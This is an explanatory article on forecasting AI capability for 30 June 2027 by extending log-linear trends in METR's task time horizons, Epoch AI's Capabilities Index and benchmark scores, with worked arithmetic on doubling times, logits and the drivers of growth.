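# Forecasting AI benchmark performance for mid-2027 from log-linear trends

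## What is a log-linear capability trend?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They plot each AI model's score against its release date. On several of these charts, the best models of each period lie close to a straight line when the vertical axis has a logarithmic or similar scale. Such growth is called log-linear, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Forecasters extend these lines to a future date, such as 30 June 2027, to estimate what models should be able to do by then.

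The trend lines that matter most here come from METR and Epoch AI. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can finish by themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, merges dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A step up the vertical axis means something different on each chart, though the charts look alike.

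### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 110 to 120. On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200.

Take a quantity that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every six months. Over two years it runs through 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. On ordinary graph paper the successive rises are 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the curve gets steeper all the way. The base-2 logarithms of the same five numbers are about 3.9, 4.9, 5.9, 6.9 and 7.9, which is a straight line that climbs one unit every half year. (Another base would change the labels on the axis and leave the line straight.)

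The usual measure of such a line's steepness is its doubling time. If a quantity doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t days, or 2^(365/D) in a year. The last column below uses a doubling time of 213 days, or about seven months.

| Doubling time D | Factor per year | Factor over seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 212 days | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 120 days | 8.2 | 3.4 |
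| 90 days | 16.6 | 5.2 |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every 212 days grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 106 days grows almost 11-fold. The time needed to reach a target is the number of doublings, log2(target/start), multiplied by the doubling time. Going from one hour to 167 hours, a month of working time, requires 7.4 doublings, which take about 4.3 years at 212 days each.

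### What goes on the vertical axis

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of tasks solved, which can't exceed 100%, so a log-linear trend can describe them only for a while. A score that starts at 20% and doubles every year reaches 80% after two years and can't double again. Real scores tend to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off.

Statisticians often replace a percentage p with its logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), because the logit has no upper or lower bound. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1, a model at 90% has odds of 9, and a model at 98.8% has odds of about 81. The climb from 50% to 90% therefore covers about the same distance on a logit axis as the climb from 90% to 98.8%. Near the test's maximum score, a single question can change the odds a lot. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer lifts a model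 from 98% to 99% and roughly doubles its odds.

By that stage the benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Its makers or their rivals then release a harder test, and the series of scores ends. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a pile of short lines, each on its own scale, that can't be joined into a long trend. If a test hard enough for the models of 2027 does not yet exist, nobody can forecast their scores on it.

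METR measures AI capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task can take a person a second, a year or longer, so the scale has no upper limit. It also has a true zero, so "twice as long" has a clear meaning and a logarithmic axis is suitable. Human time also makes different kinds of tasks comparable, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a common currency.

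Unlike both, ECI has no natural unit or zero, and chart-makers plot it on a linear axis. Its units come from a logistic model, the same kind that underlies the logit, so its scores are in effect already logarithmic.

### How METR gets a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a METR paper, introduced the measure. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps of a programmer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Longer tasks include finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). One of the longest, writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a trading simulation, takes eight hours.

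METR first had professionals with about five years of experience on average do the tasks, and timed more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on the logarithmic scale. If one person needs 20 minutes and another 80, the task counts as 40 minutes long. However, Kwa and colleagues assigned a flat eight hours to the machine-learning research tasks and estimated the lengths of 21 others that lacked a usable human success. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the lengths in the larger suite rest on an expert's value because the timings were missing or invalid.

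METR then ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that lets it type commands and see the output. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, so partial progress below that mark counts as a failure.

For each model there is now a long list of task lengths with a success or a failure against each, and on the whole the failures pile up among the long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the study, put the models of early 2025 at nearly 100% on tasks under four minutes and below 10% on tasks over about four hours. Kwa and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the list with this formula:

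p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, p is the chance that the model succeeds, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are those that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Models tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together, so METR gives each task in a family of n the weight 1/√n. A family of nine similar tasks therefore counts as three tasks.

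With natural logarithms the formula has an equivalent form that suits pencil and paper:

p/(1−p) = (h/t)^β

Suppose a model succeeds in 36 of 40 attempts at 10-minute tasks and 10 of 40 attempts at 270-minute tasks. Its odds of success are 36 to 4, or 9, on the short tasks and 10 to 30, or one third, on the long ones. The odds fell by a factor of 27 when the tasks became 27 times as long, so β = 1 and the odds equal h/t. On the short tasks h/10 = 9, so the 50% horizon, h, is 90 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, and solving 90/t = 4 gives an 80% horizon of 22.5 minutes.

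| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 | 90% |
| 22.5 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 90 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 270 minutes | 1/3 | 25% |
| 8 hours | 3/16 | 16% |

The example has two groups of tasks and two unknowns, so the curve fits both groups exactly. With 170 tasks, the points scatter around the curve. The slope matters as well as the horizon. A second model with the same h of 90 minutes but β = 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of under six minutes. The example's β of 1 is plausible. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in their study. The ratio is close to 4, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

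Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, give a general definition of the horizon. If p(t) is a model's average success rate on tasks of human length t, and it falls steadily as t grows, then the q-horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = q. This definition doesn't require METR's particular curve, and they fitted a more flexible one. Their curve suggests that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes would be much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on a logarithmic axis.

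A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works, as METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate applies to two-hour tasks as a group, not to each one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

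### How Epoch AI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

METR had to build a task suite and pay people to do it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind ECI, which needs neither, because it works from scores that already exist. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many pairs of models had never taken the same test, and the method bridges such gaps. It assumes that each model has one capability number C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

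score = σ(α(C − D)).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. The slope reflects how widely the questions differ in difficulty.

A made-up example shows how models with no benchmark in common can be placed on the same scale. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has difficulty 0. An old model scores 30% on the easy benchmark. The logit of 30% is −0.85, so the old model's capability is −0.85. A middle model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 2.94, and 40% on the hard one. The logit of 40% is −0.41, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 0.41 above the middle model's capability, at 3.35. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 80%, a logit of 1.39, so its capability is 4.74, which is 5.6 units above the old model's. In the real fit, the slopes are also unknown, and one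 linking model would not be enough. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and used least squares to adjust all the numbers together until predicted scores matched actual scores as closely as possible.

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed both by assigning WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index applies the same method to updated data and rescales the result to other units. Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between ECI scores are meaningful, but their ratios and logarithms are not. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 1.05.

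It is harder to say what a difference in capability scores means in practice. Ho and colleagues tried to translate their scores into METR's time horizons, and found a linear relationship between C and the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula is horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), apparently in minutes. It gives GPT-4 just under 4 minutes, in line with METR's figure, and GPT-5 about 3 hours, somewhat more than METR measured. If this relationship holds, a straight line in ECI on an ordinary axis corresponds to a straight line in time horizon on a logarithmic axis. However, a single score hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their C predicts and worse on a test with images.

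### Fitting the line

METR computes each model's horizon from that model's own runs, and Epoch AI's fit uses no dates, so neither method builds in the straight line that appears when the results are plotted over time. Nguyen and Fithian make this point about METR's horizons. They criticize METR's estimates in other respects but do not dispute the exponential growth.

In the last stage, the analyst plots the results against release date and draws a line through the frontier models, those at or near the best known level when they came out. Developers also release small, cheap models, so a line through every model would partly track the mix of products on sale, whereas forecasters usually want to know what the best available system can do by a certain date. Release dates are public, but using them leaves out models that a company has trained and kept in-house. METR also cautions that its list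 is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

For time horizons the fitted line is

log2(h) = a + b × (years since a reference date).

The intercept a is the line's level on the reference date, and the slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 365/b days. For example, with a = 6 and b = 2, the line starts at 2^6 = 64 minutes and reaches 2^9 = 512 minutes eighteen months later. On an ECI chart, the slope is in index units per year. Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.55 units per year for frontier models (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which corresponds to a horizon doubling time of about four months under their conversion formula.

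In a forecast several years long, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the starting level, but in a forecast for mid-2027 the two matter about equally. Kwa and colleagues compared the two errors for o1, an OpenAI model with a measured horizon of 39 minutes, and a target of 167 hours, which is eight doublings away. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, reaching the target would take one more doubling time, about 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice their estimate, it would take 4.8 more years. They also trusted their slope more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy or too hard shifts all the models together and leaves the slope about the same. Over seven months, with a fitted doubling time of 212 days, the forecast would be too low by a factor of two if the true doubling time were half the fitted one, or if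 the starting level used were half the true one.

### The extrapolation of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted thirteen frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, starting with GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds, and ending with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, or growth by a factor of 2.8 to 4.4 per year. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, so requiring a higher success rate lowered the line but barely changed its slope. Other periods and later data give different doubling times.

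"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" then extends the trend to a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month. According to the abstract, if the results carry over to real software work, AI systems will within five years be "capable of automating many software tasks that currently take humans a month". The body of the paper gives a central estimate of late 2029 for reaching that horizon, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The steeper trend from 2024 and 2025 alone, which is based on six models, gives a 50% probability of reaching it between the start of 2027 and early 2028.

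Kwa and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. The interval covered noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. It left out any future change in the growth rate and any gap between test tasks and real work, which they thought caused most of the uncertainty. People did not always include these caveats when they shared the chart. Second Thoughts soon complained that many readers took the study to mean that AI would replace most workers in five years.

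The practice spread anyway. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, explained that it used METR's line because "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". It then asked forecasters for their own doubling times and allowed the trend to curve. Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* compared the trend to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the plot helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development.

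By October 2026, work on other subjects routinely used the method. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the economics of software, fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's 50% and 80% horizons to estimate when they reach a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a 2,000-hour workyear. It refits the lines 10,000 times on resampled sets of models to get a range of dates, which doesn't include the uncertainty in METR's tasks. It also excludes every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, because METR considers its present tasks too short to measure them reliably.

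## What do the straight lines give for mid-2027?

A point extrapolation needs a starting level, a slope and the number of days to the target date. For the time horizon, a usable start is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, 510 days before 30 June 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 is a safer start than the later Claude Mythos Preview, because METR added that model to its chart in May 2026 on the same day that it warned about measurements above 16 hours.

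### The time horizon and its published slopes

In January 2026 METR fitted its trend over three periods. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days for all models since 2019, every 131 days for models from 2023 on, and every 89 days for models from 2024 on.

At the middle doubling time of 131 days, 510 days contain 3.89 doublings. That multiplies 12 hours by 2^3.89, or 14.9, to give about 180 hours, slightly more than the 167 hours that METR counts as a month of work. A doubling time of 196.5 days gives 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks, and one of 89 days gives 640 hours, or almost four months.

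Other sources give different slopes. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* rounds the trend since 2024 to one doubling every four months, or about 122 days. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg takes doubling times of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023 from METR's results file, with models up to April 2026. The table applies every slope to the same 12 hours.

| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time | 50% horizon on 30 June 2027 |
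|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original, 170 tasks | 212 days | 64 hours |
| 2019 to late 2025 | enlarged, 228 tasks (original for models before 2023) | 196.5 days | 73 hours |
| 2019 to April 2026 | METR's results file | 188 days | 79 hours |
| 2023 to late 2025 | original | 165 days | 100 hours |
| 2023 to late 2025 | enlarged | 131 days | 180 hours |
| 2023 to April 2026 | METR's results file | 129 days | 190 hours |
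| 2024 on, rounded to four months | original | 122 days | 220 hours |
| 2024 to late 2025 | original | 109 days | 310 hours |
| 2024 to late 2025 | enlarged | 89 days | 640 hours |

Slopes that METR published side by side give mid-2027 forecasts ranging from 73 to 640 hours, a ninefold difference due only to the choice of fitting period. The low forecast assumes a doubling every 196.5 days, or 2.6 doublings in 510 days, and the high one assumes a doubling every 89 days, or 5.7 doublings. The frontier rose faster after 2023 than before, so a fit that leaves out the early years is steeper.

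The result also depends on which tasks are used. For models since 2024, the switch to the enlarged suite shortened the doubling time from 109 to 89 days, which doubles the result for mid-2027. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models. With the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

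The January slopes are also a little too steep. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. The 12-hour starting point already includes this correction, since Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, found the same figure on METR's page in April.

*METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling every three months for models of 2025 and every four months for models of 2024 and 2025. These values match METR's 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, so the post's labels are probably off by a year. The post uses 3.5 months and forecasts a slowdown to the earlier seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every 3.5 months until the end of 2026 and every seven months afterwards reaches about 184 hours by mid-2027. A straight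 line with a doubling time of 131 days gives almost the same result.

The date when the horizon reaches one month of work (167 hours) depends heavily on the starting point. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts it at the end of 2027 with four-month doublings and at the end of 2029 with seven-month doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the line with 122-day doublings gets there in May 2027 and the line with 196.5-day doublings in February 2028. The post advises against extending the lines much past one month, predicting that progress will speed up once AI automates significant parts of AI research. Five of the nine results above exceed one month.

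METR has since changed its tasks again. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated chart adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and some capabilities still improve exponentially on it. A forecaster who starts from a horizon on the new tasks should take the slope from them too, because combining a starting point from one suite with a slope from another would add a jump to the forecast that doesn't reflect any improvement in the models.

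### Starting from a record model or from the fitted line

Cotra's article shows how much one new model can move a forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from its horizon of 12 hours, the same slope gives about 38 hours for the end of 2026. For 30 June 2027, the trend gives about 40 hours starting from Opus 4.5 and about 73 hours starting from Opus 4.6.

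A fitted line dampens such jumps because it averages over several models. METR's January table has four models from 2025 that each beat the ones before: Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, OpenAI's o3 at 121, GPT-5 at 214 and Opus 4.5 at 320. A least-squares line through the logarithms of these values has a doubling time of 120 days and reaches about 9 hours on 5 February 2026. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is a third above the line. Extending the line to the target date gives about 170 hours, and starting from Opus 4.6 with the same slope gives about 230. The ratio between the two forecasts is the same at any date because their lines are parallel on a logarithmic axis.

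The better starting point depends on why the record lies above the line. The gap may be luck. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A forecaster who always picks the highest measurement will often pick an overestimate. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* adds that on the chart of 80% horizons, Opus 4.6 lies almost exactly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. But if models did improve faster in early 2026, the line is out of date and the record is the better starting point. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally either, but still concludes that her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

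If METR's human times are wrong, the record and the line shift together, so neither starting point avoids the error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

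### Adding points to the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 on the index in September 2026. OpenAI began rolling out the model on 3 September, 300 days before the target date. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, it would rise another 11.5 points in those 300 days, to 178.5.

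OpenAI has measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). At that rate, the index would reach 180.5 in mid-2027. At a rounded 16 points a year, it would reach 180.2.

Epoch AI also publishes weekly values for its fitted line up to 1 January 2027, when the line is at 169.95. Extending it another 180 days gives 176.9. This differs from 178.5 almost entirely because Astra was 1.7 points above the line at its release, a level the line reaches about six weeks later. Of the earlier records, GPT-5.3 Codex was 0.9 points below the line in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it in April. At 14 points a year, starting from GPT-5.3 Codex gives 175.8 for mid-2027, and starting from GPT-5.5 Pro gives 178.3.

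Even the fitted line is slightly too high as a forecast of the best public model's score on 30 June 2027. It runs through record models on their release dates, but the record doesn't change between releases. Epoch AI counts thirteen records in the 21 months to June 2026, roughly one every 53 days. On an arbitrary date the best model is therefore about a month old on average, which puts its score about one point below the line.

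The choice of fitting period affects this forecast far less than the time-horizon forecast. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose by an average of 11.2 points a year. Extending that slope from Astra's score of 167 gives 176 for mid-2027, two or three points lower than with a slope of 14 points a year.

METR investigated Anthropic's research and found that the company's own version of the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public frontier has shown no similar acceleration so far. It rose 17 points in the 392 days from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, or about 16 points a year. If it rose at 1.9 times 14 points a year from September 2026 on, it would reach about 189 by mid-2027.

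### From index points to time horizons

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula relating capability to time horizon on their paper's own scale, so ECI scores must be converted to that scale first. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. On the paper's scale, they score 1.81 and 2.65. Twenty ECI points therefore equal 0.84 units on the paper's scale, and one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

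In the formula, the horizon is proportional to exp(3.69 × C), so it doubles whenever C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.188 units, which is about 4.5 ECI points. Dividing Epoch AI's 14 points a year by three doublings a year, the rate if the horizon doubles every four months, gives a similar 4.7 points. As a rule of thumb, then, a gain of about five ECI points doubles the time horizon. This should also hold for the 80% horizon as long as it keeps growing at the same pace as the 50% horizon, as it did in METR's original data. The 11.5 to 13.5 points between Astra and mid-2027 would then multiply the 80% horizon by about five or six.

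Under the full formula, an ECI of 178.5 corresponds to C = 3.85 and a 50% horizon of about 250 hours, and the fitted line's 176.9 corresponds to about 195 hours. Both horizons are close to the results for doubling times of 122 to 131 days. This agreement is weak evidence, because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's horizons, and to models far below this level. For Opus 4.6, with an ECI of 155, the formula gives 6.5 hours, about half of METR's estimate. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from ECI greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can do.

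### From index points to test scores

To get an implied score on a single benchmark, a forecaster puts the projected ECI and that benchmark's fitted difficulty D and slope α into the logistic formula behind the index. Three made-up benchmarks illustrate how the same rise in the index affects scores.

| Benchmark | D | α per ECI point | Score at 167 | Score at 178.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of similar difficulty | 165 | 0.10 | 55% | 79% |
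| Questions of widely differing difficulty | 165 | 0.05 | 52% | 66% |
| Similar difficulty, much harder | 185 | 0.10 | 14% | 34% |

The accuracy of the result depends on the fit for that benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They think the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost every model so far scores near zero, where the sigmoid is flat, so the implied scores on those tests would be too low. A multiple-choice test with four options also needs a correction, since guessing alone yields 25%.

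### A percentage score on three scales

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best score on its text-only questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. The two results are about 600 days apart, and the target date is about 280 days after the second.

The score grew by a factor of 4.6 in the 600 days between these two points. If it kept growing at that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.03 in the next 280 days and reach 125%, which is impossible. The straight line through the two points on a logarithmic axis crosses 100% around the beginning of April 2027.

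The logit avoids this. The odds of a right answer rose from 0.155 in early 2025 to 1.59 in September 2026, about a tenfold increase, so they doubled roughly every 178 days. At that rate, they would triple to 4.7 in another 280 days, which corresponds to a score of 4.7/5.7, or about 83%.

A straight line on an ordinary axis gives almost the same result, 84%, because both scores are on the steep middle part of the sigmoid, which is nearly straight. The two forecasts differ more by the end of 2027, when the ordinary line is at about 99%, shortly before it too passes 100%, and the logit line is at about 91%.

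The choice of scale is thus a claim about how the quantity grows. A good fit to past scores doesn't prove that claim, since any two points lie on a straight line on all three scales. A forecaster also has to consider which values the quantity can reach, and a percentage score may have a ceiling below 100%. If a tenth of the exam's official answers were wrong and models could get at most 90%, the same logit method would forecast about 79%.

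The index gives the same score as the logit. Epoch AI's fitted line rose by about 23 points during those 600 days, so the exam's α is about 0.1 per point, and an ECI of 176.9 implies a score of about 83%. This agreement is expected, since both calculations extend a straight line on a logistic scale.

A logarithmic axis has no ceiling problem for time horizons, but it hides the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, frontier models moved through much of that stretch. The doubling times fitted to data from 2023 and 2024 onward include part of it, so they may be too short for a forecast that starts at 12 hours.

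### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. They are extrapolations, not yet forecasts, because each row assumes that its line stays straight until 30 June 2027 and has no uncertainty range.

| Measure | Start | Slope or scale | Days | Result for 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | doubling in 196.5 days | 510 | 73 hours |
| 50% time horizon | 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | doubling in 131 days | 510 | 180 hours |
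| 50% time horizon | 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | doubling in 122 days | 510 | 220 hours |
| 50% time horizon | 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | doubling in 89 days | 510 | 640 hours |
| 50% time horizon | 9 hours, line through four models of 2025 | doubling in 120 days | 510 | 170 hours |
| ECI | 167, GPT-6 Astra | 14 points a year | 300 | 178.5 |
| ECI | 167, GPT-6 Astra | 16 points a year | 300 | 180.2 |
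| ECI | 169.95, fitted line on 1 January 2027 | 14.2 points a year | 180 | 176.9 |
| 50% time horizon from ECI | ECI of 178.5 | conversion formula | none | 250 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | 61.4% | straight on a logarithmic axis | 280 | 125%, impossible |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | 61.4% | straight on a logit axis | 280 | 83% |

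## Why would progress follow a straight line, and what could change its slope?

The accuracy of the extrapolations to 30 June 2027 depends on whether their slopes hold. To judge that, a forecaster needs an idea of what caused each slope and whether that cause will last.

### Inputs that multiply every year

Training a model takes compute, the total number of calculations the chips carry out. Researchers also keep finding more efficient methods, which get better results from the same compute. Analysts multiply raw compute by the efficiency of the methods to get effective compute. If a company uses four times the raw compute with methods that are 2.5 times as efficient, its effective compute grows tenfold.

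Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute E adds the same number of points, k, to a model's score:

score = a + k × log10(E)

If E grows by a constant factor each year, the score rises in a straight line whose slope is k times the yearly rise in log10(E). For time horizons, the logarithm of the horizon rises this way instead of the score.

*METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. With Epoch AI's 14 index points a year, k would be 14. The post also cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that raw compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, which means it doubles every 183 to 230 days. METR's long-run doubling times for time horizons, 196.5 and 212 days, fall within that range. The match is suggestive at best, because any two quantities that grow exponentially can be made to line up like this. The post calls it "a bit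 suspicious" that horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue all grow about tenfold a year, but treats coincidence as the more likely explanation.

Comparing different kinds of tasks gives better evidence for a common cause. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, describes one comparison by two colleagues on his blog, joelbkr. Models are much worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen than at writing code, but their time horizons on both have grown at very similar rates. We would expect this if the same growing inputs drove both. Becker starts by assuming that the slope is similar in every field, though he doesn't think this is literally true.

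In this account, progress follows a straight line only if effective compute multiplies by the same factor each year. If a company started with 10 units and instead added 10 each year, it would have 20 after one year, 30 after two and 40 after three. With k at 14, its models would gain 4.2 points in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

Sales have helped pay for the growth so far. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased. More revenue buys more compute, which should produce better models and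 more revenue. This loop could keep the line straight or bend it in either direction.

### Small gains in reliability, much longer tasks

A second mechanism concerns time horizons in particular. Suppose a task consists of n steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task. The model then completes the whole task with probability q^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

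n = ln 0.5 / ln q

| Success per step, q | 50% length | 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 98% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. For small error rates, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months.

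The same arithmetic turns the forecasts for mid-2027 into error rates. If each minute of human work counts as a step, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours corresponds to one fatal error in about 1,040 minutes of work. A doubling time of 131 days gives a horizon of 180 hours in mid-2027, which corresponds to one fatal error in about 15,600 minutes. To reach it, models would have to eliminate fourteen of every fifteen fatal errors they now make.

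*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* tests this kind of model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, against METR's data. Under that assumption, an AI's 50% horizon should be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of nearly 4 is fairly close. GPT-5's results fit less well. If every step carried the same independent risk, GPT-5 should have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for nearly all tasks close to its horizon, but this happened on only about a third of them. Some tasks evidently contain a step that GPT-5 can't do at all, and making fewer mistakes on the other steps won't help it complete those tasks.

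Models can also notice and repair their mistakes. If a model gets 99% of steps right and repairs half its errors, its effective error rate is 0.5% and its 50% length is 138 steps instead of 69. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the length is 693 steps. Better self-correction could lengthen the horizon quickly even if models made as many mistakes as before.

This mechanism explains why modest improvements can have such large effects on the horizon, but not why error rates should fall at a steady pace. Explaining that pace still requires something like the steady growth of inputs.

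### The break of 2024

The slope has already changed once in the period that forecasters use. Epoch AI dates the change to the first reasoning models in September 2024, and compares growth of 14 points a year since then with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The best score also jumped from 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 136.6 (OpenAI's o1-mini), which is more than a year of growth at the older pace.

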